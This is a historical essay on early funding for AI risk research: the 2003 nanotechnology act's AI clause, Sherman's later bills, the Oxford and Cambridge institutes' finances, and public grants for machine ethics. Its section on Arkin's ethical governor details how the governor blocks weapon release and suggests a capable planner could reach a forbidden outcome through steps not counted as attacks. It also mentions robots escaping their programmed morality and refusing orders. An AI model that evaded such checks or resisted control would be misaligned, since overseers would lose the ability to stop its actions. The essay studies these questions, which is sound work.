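Section 5(c) orders the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needs standards or guidelines. The study had to cover six topics, including self-replicating machines, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The National Research Council's *Statement of Task* repeats the list word for word, so its reviewers had a legal duty to consider AI. But they could have met this narrow duty by discussing faster computer chips, without asking whether people could control the AI running on them.

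This refutes the strong form of the common defence, that only technologists cared. Both houses of Congress passed a law that mentioned superhuman AI two years before FHI opened and more than a decade before Bostrom told The Register that the control problem had been almost completely ignored. The clause was still there after Congress amended the act in December 2022.

Congress's intent is harder to judge. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, suggested a generous reading, that Congress wanted to guard against an unlikely but extremely serious danger, and a cynical one, that it was trying to calm the public with an empty concession to worries it considered irrational. They thought critics could take the defeat of the 5% proposal as a sign that Congress never intended to carry out the more radical parts of the section. But they also quoted John Marburger, the president's science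 adviser, who called the provisions on social concerns "heavy machinery" and saw in them an extraordinary level of interest.

Both readings are probably right, but about different people. Sherman was plainly serious, since he raised the subject at the hearing, wrote the amendment and fought for the money. His colleagues were willing to let him add a sentence that required no spending.

### How much 5% would have been

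The act authorised $385 million for NSF's nanotechnology work in 2005, and 5% of that is $19.25 million. Sherman's proposal covered all the agencies in the bill, so it would have reserved about $40.5 million of the $809.8 million that the final act authorised for five agencies that year. These figures are ceilings, because Congress decides separately each year how much of an authorised sum to provide.

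| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| 5% of the 2005 authorisation for all five agencies | $40.5 million |
| 5% of NSF's 2005 authorisation | $19.25 million |
| Estimated spending of the whole AI safety field, 2015 | $3.28 million |
| Singularity Institute's income, 2010 | $915,000 |
| Three large gifts to the institute, 2007 | $323,000 |
| Institute's funds at the end of 2004 | $32,000 |

The NSF share alone would have been more than three and a half times the Singularity Institute's total income from 2010 to 2013. When FHI opened in 2005, it had enough money to fund a few people for three years.

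Most of the reserve would have gone to other subjects, such as toxic particles, privacy, patents and jobs. If 1% of NSF's share had gone to work on superhuman AI, it would have provided $192,500 a year. That was six times what the institute had in the bank at the end of 2004, and most of the $226,000 it was paying its four full-time employees in early 2011. The advocates needed so little money that even a minor item in a federal programme could have changed their position.

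But the committee voted down the 5% reserve, so the early advocates can't be blamed for failing to apply for it. The final act gave them a research programme with no minimum budget. At the hearing, Colvin had guessed that less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion going to nanotechnology that year went to studying its effects on society, ethics and the environment. If she was right, the reserve would have multiplied that spending at least fivefold.

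### Near-term hazards came first

Before the act, NSF had tried to fund research on social consequences. It invited such proposals in its 2001 nanotechnology competition, but received few and funded none. The National Academy of Sciences' explanation, given in the charter for the House Committee on Science's April hearing, was that social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers in a competition designed for those fields. Research on social consequences was one of six optional additions to a proposal, and the committees that reviewed the research centres included no social scientists. NSF's social science directorate received none of that year's nanotechnology money.

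A proposal on superhuman AI would have had almost no chance in 2001. But by 2003 NSF was requiring new fabrication centres to cover social implications, and its social scientists were going to help review the proposals. The small number of applicants also suggests that a good proposal would have faced little competition. Similarly, the Environmental Protection Agency received only a handful of responses to its call for research on environmental harm, compared with more than a hundred to its call for useful applications of nanotechnology.

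Colvin's testimony shows where the money was likely to go. She wanted Congress to concentrate on health and environmental effects, because nanoparticles were already in cosmetics and scientists knew very little about what they did in the body. She noted that the government's official list of technical goals for nanotechnology did not include self-replicating machines, and said that most academic researchers in the field saw serious problems with the idea. Because money was limited, she thought it made more sense to study the hazards that already existed.

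She also proposed a way of reviewing applications that would have made this preference hard to escape. Every study of social impact starts from a guess about what the technology will be able to do. Colvin wanted nanotechnology researchers to judge that guess, and specialists in ethics, social science or the environment to judge the rest. This is a reasonable safeguard against nonsense, but a proposal about superhuman AI would first have had to convince chemists and materials scientists, most of whom had never worked on AI, that its starting point was plausible. The House Committee on Science similarly stressed that research on social effects should consider whether its scenarios were feasible. The funder would not have told advocates to drop the subject, as the hypothetical trust with the hospital robots did, but its reviewers would probably have preferred proposals on other subjects.

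The programme's purpose was a further obstacle. Members of both parties repeatedly mentioned genetically modified food, which European consumers had rejected, and they hoped that early research on risks would spare nanotechnology the same fate. Colvin said that her centre had a mandate to clear obstacles to commercial use, and that a lack of public acceptance might be one of them. Three of the eleven activities that Fisher and Mahajan counted in the final act concerned American leadership, competitiveness and rapid deployment. Unlike research that found a manageable hazard, a paper arguing that the technology might help to end the human species would not advance these goals.

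Winner expected government money to make critics timid. He told the committee not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act", because scholars who study the ethics of a technology tend to become friendly with the people developing it and then raise only trivial questions. He said bioethicists rarely say no. The early AI risk advocates' patrons left them freer to criticize, since Tallinn, for example, was paying for research on the danger that worried him.

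Peterson's experience is the closest precedent for what might have happened to AI risk. Her group also worried about a technology decades away that most specialists doubted. She complained in her written testimony that only the near-term view of nanotechnology was reaching policymakers, and asked Congress to have unbiased physicists hear both sides on whether molecular manufacturing could work. David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, had questioned Kurzweil closely about how a machine could copy itself, and put a broad study into the House bill. The study was to examine the current technology and the main barriers, seek a consensus on feasibility and, if the answer was yes, estimate a date and recommend a research agenda.

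The final act kept only a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into larger structures. This is much closer to ordinary chemistry than the miniature factories Peterson had in mind. Although she had won a hearing and a sponsor, Congress replaced her question with a less controversial one. The AI clause survived the same negotiations and became more explicit, perhaps because it didn't require anyone to rule on a dispute within the field Congress was funding.

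### Could the early advocates have used the opening?

Nobody from the Singularity Institute testified in April 2003. Kurzweil, who joined its board in 2007, spoke at the hearing as an inventor and an optimist. The institute was still in Atlanta, had hardly any money, and still stated its purpose as building a self-improving AI. Winner's question about why taxpayers should pay for a successor species would have been awkward for it. Sherman wanted to prevent people from creating such a successor by accident, so he was unlikely to sponsor a group that intended to create one, even a friendly one.

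The institute's work fit the act much better after 2005, once it had turned to the dangers of AI and was preparing its first Summit. The act authorised money until 2008, and its new research centres had to include work on social concerns. An institute researcher with a university partner could have proposed a small study of superhuman AI and quoted the statute in support, but nobody at the institute seems to have tried.

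Peterson showed that reaching politicians was easier than winning a grant. She ran a small nonprofit, held a bachelor's degree and promoted ideas that Colvin described as highly controversial, but the committee still invited her. At the hearing she told Sherman that a picture of the world in 30 years might be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, but is definitely wrong if it doesn't. Sherman was still using her line in speeches 23 years later. Since one remark stayed with him that long, a briefing from people who had spent years on the control problem might have too.

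The early advocates don't seem to have explained why they kept away from Washington. The institute's staff were reluctant to publish, which clashed with the act's call for widely available results, and some of them disliked applying for grants. Both attitudes would have discouraged them, but neither was a reason to refuse to talk to a congressman.

They could have had a better reason, though there is no evidence that it was theirs. Telling a government that a technology is dangerously powerful may make the government want it. Peterson warned the committee that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament", and suggested that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project that everyone could watch. She thought it could succeed in 10 to 15 years. When Brad Miller, a North Carolina Democrat, said that the United States was perhaps behind several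 other countries and asked whether they were pausing over ethics or safety, she replied that in Asia it was "full steam ahead". Appealing to a Congress that worried about losing races was risky for anyone who thought AI needed more time.

So the act was at best an unlikely source of grants. Sherman was a more realistic opportunity, because he already cared about the subject, he stayed in office, and meeting him would have cost little. But he belonged to the minority party in 2003 and could not secure money even for his own proposal. He could offer an audience, a place in the public record and perhaps an invitation to testify. None of these would have covered the advocates' expenses, but they would have linked the subject to someone other than Thiel and Kurzweil.

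### Sherman after 2003

Sherman kept raising the subject. In 2005 he told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that engineers were about three decades away from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. In *Engineered Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007), a speech he gave to a health technology conference and updated in 2013, he called the issue more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons and described a simple version of the intelligence explosion.

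He was careless about the evidence. He told the conference that the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, but Colvin had said 45 and Winner had declined to give a number.

Sherman's 2007 speech is closer to the early advocates' programme than anything he said in 2003. He said he had urged DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, to design computers to be as useful as possible without becoming self-aware, "or at least" without ambition. He wanted philosophers, scientists and theologians to start work on the problem immediately, and feared that society would waste the decades it had. His notes cite the 2003 hearing, a magazine article and a speech by Oliver Wendell Holmes, but nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, which is weak evidence that the advocates had not reached him by then. In 2008 he held hearings on whether the treaty against the spread of nuclear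 weapons could serve as a model for controlling the new technologies.

Sherman spoke at UCLA again in June 2026, and his office released the text as *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). He told the graduates that the world was spending trillions of dollars on making AI more powerful and "basically nothing" on making it controllable. This time he did mention Yudkowsky's work, though not by name, summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. He had just introduced a bill to fund research on what he called a small box on top of the big box, which is the AI. The small box would monitor the AI for signs of self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct or self-direction, and stop them from developing.

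Four days later he offered the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026). It would state Congress's opinion that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control AI systems' ability to preserve themselves, copy themselves or set their own goals. Like the clause he won in 2003, it provided no money.

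## The Future of Humanity Institute and its Cambridge counterpart

In June 2005, James Martin gave Oxford University £60 million. Martin, a British author and entrepreneur in computing, thought university researchers had become too specialised. According to Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005), the gift was meant to encourage more imaginative research on the dangers and opportunities ahead, with global warming and shorter working hours as examples. AI was not among them, but a small part of the money paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which gave the early AI risk advocates a base in a university.

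Bostrom was well placed to ask for it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, from 2003 he held a fellowship at Oxford from the British Academy, which supports the humanities largely with government money. So he had mostly public funding at about the time he published the paperclip argument, though presumably not because of it. The fellowship put him in the Faculty of Philosophy, which gave him access to the university's development office. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom had already met Martin. FHI staff also told a story that Oxford seated the two together at a dinner for its biggest donors, but the details are hazy twenty years later.

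Martin stayed involved. Sandberg recalls that he argued for FHI when he visited Oxford and took a special interest in its research. *James Martin’s death* (2013), a tribute posted on LessWrong, says, "Without him, there would have been no FHI." FHI's accounts largely support this claim, even though people tend to exaggerate in tributes.

### Was Martin a technology patron?

James Martin was a technologist, if the term covers anyone who made a fortune in computing or the internet. He earned his first million dollars in 1977 by lecturing executives on the coming computer revolution while on sabbatical from IBM, according to the Los Angeles Times' *James Martin dies at 79* (2013). *James Martin obituary* (Campbell-Kelly, 2013) attributes the rest of his fortune to bestselling computer textbooks, executive seminars and an IT consultancy. Martin also shared some of the Singularity Institute's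 beliefs. *Gods in the machines to usher in new age of leisure* (Newman, 2010) reported that he believed in the theory of the singularity, and that FHI was already trying to ensure that a superintelligent machine would have a "friendly goal system".

But Martin's reasons for giving were broader than Thiel's. On 12 September 2001 he gave a lecture in Hong Kong that he had rewritten because of the previous day's attacks. The first question from the audience was about an IBM operating system, and he later said this made him realise that he should turn from the details of technology to human survival. He also supported a centre in California that works against the spread of nuclear and other weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*.

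Martin's money also reached the researchers through Oxford. His gift created what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funded separate institutes on subjects such as migration, ageing and stem cells. IFTF, a forecasting institute in California, reported that the school would have £3 million a year. FHI's first funding from the school averaged about £190,000 a year, or 6% of that. There is no sign that Martin invested in AI companies, as Thiel and Tallinn did, or that he used FHI to meet the founders of such companies. Critics who dislike Thiel's politics, or who suspect donors of having a stake in AI, would have little reason to object to Martin.

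In March 2009 Martin promised the school another $50 million if Oxford could match it. Within about a year, despite a financial crisis, thirty donors had each given at least $1 million, according to *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010). They included charities, corporations and the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft.

The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* reports more than 35 applications for the matched funding, of which the school chose 19. The topics of the new institutes and programmes included vaccines, tidal power, geoengineering and cities. One was on "mind and machine", but none had AI risk in its title. FHI appears in the newsletter as an existing institute.

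These thirty donors are the best candidates in the Oxford record for a realistic alternative. The development office could reach them, and $1 million was about three and a half years of FHI's core funding at the time, before any matching. It is unknown whether they would have paid for work on AI risk, because there is no record of anyone asking them. A donor who pays for climate models may well not want to pay for philosophers to think about superintelligence. But Oxford spent a year asking rich people for money to study the future, and half the cost was already covered.

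### FHI's accounts

Sandberg gives the main sums for the years up to 2016 and a rough split of 60% from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The shares below are calculated from the sums.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | 31% |
| Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | 29% |
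| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | 22% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million | 18% |
| Total | | £4.16 million | 100% |

Sandberg also mentions £225,000 from a private donor to supplement the technology programme, but doesn't make clear whether the £760,000 includes it. If the donation was extra, the Martin School's share falls to 57% and the private share rises to 22%, so the rounded split holds either way.

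The accounts also explain why two Oxford Martin School web pages give different dates for the end of direct funding. *The Future of Humanity Institute* gives 2012, which matches the end of the original grant. *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015, which probably refers to the technology programme.

But the split of FHI's income leaves out the $1.8 million that its researchers won from FLI in 2015 and the funding from ENHANCE, the EU project on human enhancement.

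FHI probably received much less from ENHANCE than from Martin. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists ENHANCE under a 2004 call for research on science and society. Times Higher Education (2004) reported a total budget of €5.4 million (about £3.6 million) for what appears to be the same call, shared among all the winning projects. ENHANCE had four themes (cognition, mood, sport and ageing) and a coordinator in Bristol. Oxford worked on cognition, and FHI shared that work with the Uehiro Centre, a neighbouring institute for practical ethics.

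The EU's money mattered in FHI's lean early years, but it could not have replaced Martin's. If ENHANCE won a fifth of the call's budget and Oxford received a quarter of that, Oxford's share would have been about £180,000 over three years, roughly a third of what the Martin School was giving FHI in that time. Even if ENHANCE had won the entire budget, Oxford's quarter would have been £0.9 million, and the Martin School would still have supplied about half of FHI's enlarged total.

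The share of the £4.16 million that came from computing fortunes depends on two unknowns. It was at least 60% if all the money from the Martin School was originally Martin's, and nearly 80% if every private donor had also made a fortune in computing. The first assumption is less certain for the school's second grant, which it made after Soros and others had added to its funds. As for the second, the private donors included Tallinn and the internet investor Alexander Tamas, but Timelines Wiki also lists three unnamed philanthropists and the Bright Horizons Foundation for 2008–2009. Still, FHI probably depended on computing money about as much as the Singularity Institute did, although it got most of it through a university.

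FHI was not richer than the Singularity Institute at first. Its core grant of about £190,000 a year was worth a little over $300,000, half the Singularity Institute's income in 2009. FHI's advantage was that, as an Oxford institute, it could apply for other funding.

### The price of academic money

The core grant was slightly too small for the institute Bostrom had built. In 2014 an FHI manager quoted a bare cost of £55,000 per person per year, and at that rate Bostrom and his three salaried researchers would have cost £220,000 a year. Wages were lower in 2006, but a director costs more than a junior researcher. ENHANCE covered part of the gap.

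The EU had set the subject of its funding before FHI existed. It invited research on the ethics of topics such as enhancing human capacities and fusing human with non-human material, with applications due in October 2004, eight months before Martin's gift. A team could hardly have used that money to study runaway AI.

The institute's hiring followed the same pattern. Of the researchers who joined in 2006, Rebecca Roache studied the ethics of enhancement, Nicholas Shackel worked on theoretical ethics, and Rafaela Hillerbrand studied decisions under risk. Members of the Faculty of Philosophy assessed Sandberg when he applied, and he explained some neuroscience to them. None of the four came specifically to work on AI. One of the FHI books that Timelines Wiki lists for 2007 is a collection of essays on Wittgenstein.

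Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books, or more than four publications a month. Sandberg concedes that staff may have written a fair amount of this to satisfy grants.

Bostrom himself complained about having to "chase academic funding pots", in reply to a LessWrong reader who had noticed that only Bostrom and Sandberg seemed to be researching AI risk and therefore doubted that a donation would fund much of it. Bostrom answered that it would be unfortunate if donors took the scattered research as a reason not to give. FHI took grants for other subjects because it lacked donors, and the resulting papers made it look like a poor choice to the donors it wanted.

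However, FHI had its own interest in human enhancement, so the EU didn't force the subject on it. Bostrom was a transhumanist who had written about enhancement for years. He named it as one of FHI's three lines of work in a speech at the institute's founding, and in 2009 he co-edited a book on it with Savulescu. By 2011 FHI's most cited article was on cognitive enhancement. If Martin had given twice as much in 2005, Bostrom would probably still have spent part of it on enhancement.

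Sandberg's account of the turn to AI supports this reading. Around 2010 the staff decided that enhancement was likely to matter less in the coming years than catastrophic risks and AI. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011, and in 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical AI safety. A shortage of unrestricted money may have delayed this work, but Bostrom also had to discover how much there was to say about AI.

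The Martin School's second grant came at the right time and was worth about £400,000 a year, roughly double the first. Its stated purpose, to study long-range technological change and its effects on society, was broad enough to include superintelligence. Since the school didn't require FHI to drop AI risk, the grant clearly passes the fourth test for a realistic alternative. But the money probably came at least partly from Martin, so the grant is weak evidence that anyone outside computing would have paid.

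Amlin, by contrast, was a funder with no connection to the technology industry, and it came to FHI with a problem of its own. Insurers were all relying on the same few catastrophe models, so one mistake in a model could hurt the whole industry at once. FHI staff studied this risk and produced a scoring system for it in 2015. Sandberg found the subject fascinating but admits that it was not a natural fit for FHI. He also held a research fellowship from the insurer AXA, according to the World Economic Forum's *Anders Sandberg*.

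Insurers were therefore a possible source of funding, and Amlin alone gave more than all the private donors in the accounts. They were willing to pay for research on rare disasters but, so far as the record shows, only on those that affect insurance. A company that prices hurricane risk has no obvious use for a theory of superintelligence, because human extinction would leave no claims to pay.

*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives the best picture of these pressures. In it, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed much of FHI's daily work, answered questions about its finances. Beckstead also worked at FHI and warned readers that he might have asked easy questions, but the answers were frank.

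FHI had 12 staff and a budget of about £700,000. More than 80% of the money came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects, which must be Amlin's and the Martin School's. The academic funder was the school that Martin had founded, so the phrase makes FHI sound more independent of technology donors than it was.

Most FHI researchers were under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". Only Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. Tamas paid for Dewey's post. Bostrom's salary came from the project that was due to end in August 2015, which fits the Martin School's funding and not Amlin's. Both worked on AI risk, and both probably owed their freedom to money from computing or the internet. This is some of the strongest evidence for the weak version of the common defence, that others might have cared about AI risk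 but would not have paid for it.

Academic money was also more expensive to use. Oxford charged the full cost of hosting a researcher when a research council funded the post, but it could usually waive this charge for donor-funded posts. Grants ended at awkward times, and FHI had recently run down its reserves to keep two researchers on between grants. About eighteen months earlier, it had found four excellent candidates for one advertised position but could afford to hire only one.

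Despite this, FHI didn't spend much time raising private donations, although Ó hÉigeartaigh said it welcomed them. It mostly planned to seek more academic grants, and had just won one from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, for work on population ethics. By then, FHI relied on institutional funders partly by choice, even though it most wanted private money.

### What the Oxford base made possible

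In July 2008 FHI held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks, which brought together experts on different dangers, including AI. Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports* describes a policy workshop that FHI ran with another Oxford programme afterwards, on 21 July. It also describes an informal survey that asked participants how likely various disasters were before 2100.

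In the same year, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, so Yudkowsky's chapters came out with one of the most respected academic publishers. Without a partner like Bostrom, the Singularity Institute could not have arranged this with any amount of Thiel's money.

Some of the less glamorous papers were also useful. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, examined calculations that give a disaster, say, a one in a billion chance of happening. A bad theory, a bad model or a slip in the arithmetic may make the calculation wrong, and the chance of such an error is usually far greater than one in a billion, so the result offers little reassurance. The paper applied this argument to fears that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, and found earlier safety studies somewhat flawed. The argument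 applies equally well to confident assurances about AI, and a risk journal published it without anyone having to believe in superintelligence.

The Oxford base also helped FHI reach AI researchers. Hassabis spoke at the 2011 conference, soon after co-founding DeepMind. In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell gave the main address. Ó hÉigeartaigh credited FHI's efforts to raise awareness with Russell's active involvement. That may overstate FHI's role, since Russell's textbook had already mentioned friendly AI in 2009. Still, the Oxford affiliation meant that a professor could accept FHI's invitation without having to justify it to colleagues.

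The academic route was slow and diverted much effort into other subjects, but it gave the advocates a respectability that the Singularity Institute was only beginning to seek in 2011. Six years of Martin's core funding came to less than the Singularity Institute took in during 2010 and 2011 combined.

### The conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy

Being part of Oxford hindered FHI much more after the institute grew rich. In 2018 Open Philanthropy made a grant of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, but FHI never spent a large part of it because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring. Staff once counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and its arrival in FHI's account. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university the next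 year to escape the restrictions. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

This is mostly FHI's version. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, whose magazine receives money from Open Philanthropy, and the university gave him only a general statement. But some of FHI's own people blamed the institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly bill for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university.

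In 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 caused a scandal, and he repudiated it. Oxford suspended him, then concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom reports that the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

These problems came from FHI's host, not from a reliance on academic funding. The worst years came when FHI's main donor was a foundation, funded by a Facebook fortune, that shared its aims and set few conditions. FHI had outgrown the faculty, employed more non-philosophers than philosophers, and wanted to hire within weeks at an institution used to planning in decades. In its poorer years, it had few staff to hire and few grants to process, so there was less to fight about.

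The Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very large questions, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to understand. An advocate in 2008 could reasonably have expected an Oxford base to last if its work looked enough like philosophy.

### Cambridge and the conventional route

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had the most respectable founders of any of these groups. They were Huw Price, who held a chair in philosophy at Cambridge; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science; and Tallinn. If conventional funders were willing to pay for work on AI risk, these founders were the best placed to persuade them.

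The Cambridge centre made its first large funding application to the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. It asked for about £5 million for a programme with a full-time director and eight or nine postdoctoral researchers. According to Beckstead, the council came close to approving the proposal but rejected it. In April 2014, about two years after the centre began, it still had no research programme under way. It was preparing a £1.5 million application to a foundation and did not expect an answer until November.

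What it had was small and mostly private:

- £60,000 from Tallinn to start the centre
- a further £24,000, which let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week
- a promise of £50,000 a year for three years, which was £20,000 a year short of the cost of one postdoctoral researcher.

All of this came to £234,000. By comparison, the Singularity Institute, whose people were far less distinguished, raised $1.3 million in donations in 2013 alone.

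The refusal is better evidence than anything in the Singularity Institute's record, because a serious team made a serious application. But it only partly supports the common defence. The proposal came close to winning, so it had persuaded many reviewers that the subject was worth studying. The centre also asked for a very large sum at its first attempt, and its subject was existential risk in general, so the decision is weak evidence of how the council would have treated a modest project on AI. The bid came in the 2010s, after FHI had spent years making the field respectable, and a similar bid in 2005 would probably have done worse.

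The £60,000 from Tallinn, a founder of Skype, would have paid for about one researcher for one year. But it covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel, a website and workshops, all of which the centre needed before it could make a convincing application. One interested foundation normally paid only half the cost of a project, so the centre had to find the other half elsewhere. Even with the Astronomer Royal involved, the centre needed a technologist's donation to start raising conventional money.

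The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum and Barrett founded in 2011, would be a useful comparison because it was a small American group without the backing of Oxford or Cambridge. No figures for its early income have been found, so it is unclear whether it did better with conventional funders than the Cambridge centre did.

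## Public research money for machine ethics and military robots

In January 2005, when the Singularity Institute was nearly broke, NSF began funding research on how to make machines behave ethically. The award notice, NSF's *SGER* (2005), records $110,631 over two years for the computer scientists Michael Anderson (University of Hartford) and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Anderson.

Their case for the money would have sounded familiar to the early AI risk advocates. They warned that relying on machine intelligence "without some restraint can be dangerous", and called this a century-old worry that had "seen little serious scientific effort". They promised two prototypes, a position paper, a website and the AAAI symposium on machine ethics held that autumn. A government grant therefore helped start machine ethics as an organised field.

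"SGER" stands for Small Grants for Exploratory Research, a scheme for untested ideas under which NSF staff could approve a proposal without outside reviewers. The Andersons therefore mainly had to persuade one programme officer, Ephraim Glinert, rather than a panel of sceptical specialists. Glinert also handled their second grant.

One result was an adviser for health care workers. The Andersons gave a learning program examples of one kind of dilemma, in which a medical worker's duties conflict, along with the correct judgment in each. The program derived a principle that fitted the examples and applied it to new cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists the need to avert harm from increasingly autonomous machines as the first reason for such work. According to Franz's *GenEth*, the Andersons later used both NSF grants to build a more general version.

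Other public bodies paid for related work before 2014:

| Funder | Work | Dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | The Andersons and Armen, machine ethics prototypes | 2005–2006 | $110,631 |
| NSF | Michael Anderson, discovering ethical principles | 2011–2015 | $76,243 |
| US Army Research Office | Ronald Arkin, "ethical governor" for armed robots | 2006–2009 | Not published in his final report |
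| US Office of Naval Research | Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, report on military robots | Finished December 2008 | Two awards, amounts not published in the report |
| EURON, an EU-backed robotics network | Gianmarco Veruggio, roboethics roadmap | 2005–2006 | Not published in the roadmap |
| Two UK research councils | Principles of robotics | September 2010 | Paid for a retreat, not a research project |

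### How the ethical governor worked

Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted to give armed robots what he called an artificial conscience. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), lists the project's staff as Arkin at a tenth of his time, three graduate students at half time, and an undergraduate. This team probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars over three years.

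The governor was a separate piece of software between the robot's ordinary controls and its weapons. It worked as follows:

1. The ordinary controls propose an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
3. It retrieves the rules in force. These come from the laws of war, which rarely change, and from the rules of engagement, which commanders set for each mission.
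4. It checks every prohibition against the statements. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. It checks the obligations. Unless at least one rule requires an attack, it blocks the attack.
6. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. If the expected harm is still too high for the target's military importance, which commanders rate from 1 to 5, it blocks the attack.
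7. After blocking an attack, it reports which rule was responsible, so that the robot or a human commander can plan again.

Arkin's team tested this in simulation, with a drone carrying four missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone to attack every enemy it identified, so that any restraint had to come from the governor. In one test the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because they were in a cemetery, which its rules protected as cultural property. In another it found a convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings and allowed the attack, although the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

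These tests showed that software could apply rules to a scene somebody had already described correctly. The team invented the weapon figures and the limits on harm, and assumed that a robot could tell soldiers from civilians, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

The design still closely resembles Tallinn's tripwires and the small box in Sherman's 2026 bill. An obvious next question for the Army, and one an early advocate could have offered to study, was whether a governor would still work if the system under it planned better than the people who wrote the rules. Arkin's governor examined only lethal actions, so a clever enough planner might achieve the result of a forbidden attack through steps that did not count as attacks.

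Arkin also used the Army's money to survey soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, but 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Arkin inferred that they might care more about a robot's ethics than about keeping it under human control. The typical respondent was a well-educated young man who liked robots, so the survey is weak evidence of public opinion. But the early advocates were asking much the same question about ethics and control in more powerful machines.

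### What the funded projects did with superhuman machines

The Andersons and Armen did not mention machines smarter than people in their summary for NSF, though nothing in it ruled them out. The other projects mostly postponed the subject.

The Italian roboticist Veruggio coined the word "roboethics". EURON paid for his project in 2005, and a week of meetings in Genoa early the next year led to the *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006), to which more than 50 people contributed. He predicted in the introduction that humanity would soon live alongside its "first alien intelligence", but he limited the roadmap to the next ten years and set aside robot consciousness and free will as premature.

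But Veruggio did give the long term some attention. He described robots that would surpass human intelligence as one of the most ambitious aims of robotics. He expected greater autonomy to make robots less predictable, and recommended that operators be able to limit that autonomy. He reported the view of J. Storrs Hall, an AI writer who later led the Foresight Institute, that machines would exceed people intellectually and morally. He also listed the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, among the organisations worth consulting. He called the roadmap an "open work" that others should extend, so the early advocates could have offered him a chapter on what might happen after the first ten years.

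*Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), written for the Navy by Lin, Bekey and Abney, includes a short passage on robots "running amok". They thought enemies might soon hack a robot, but that robots would not radically improve their own intelligence and escape their programmed morality for "quite some time". They also noted that an enemy could use a robot's off switch. They wrote that, for people who feared a machine uprising, the prudent course would be to ban or greatly slow research on autonomous robots. They left open the possibility of such an uprising in the distant future.

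This was a polite postponement, but Lin and colleagues had also promised not to "encumber" research on military robots, and admitted that caution conflicts with the outlook of military planners. A Navy grant could evidently cover a page on runaway machines, but a whole project that might recommend delay would have been much harder to get funded.

The British principles left the least room for the subject. In September 2010 the research councils for engineering and for the arts and humanities held a retreat on robotics. The law professor Lilian Edwards, who blogged as Pangloss, described it in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (Pangloss, 2010) as two and a half days with about eighteen other experts from fields including performance, journalism and philosophy. The group put the principles online in 2011 and later published them formally as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues,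 2016).

Boden and colleagues held that robots are "simply tools" and that responsibility for them always lies with people. This is a sensible legal rule because it stops a manufacturer from blaming the machine. It is weaker as a prediction because it leaves out machines that pursue a goal in ways their owners cannot stop. The group complained that there had already been fear-mongering about robots, and they did not want to lose the press's trust, as they thought scientists working on genetically modified crops had. They also promised to contact journalists who published mistaken stories. They would probably have seen an advocate's warnings of human extinction as more fear-mongering.

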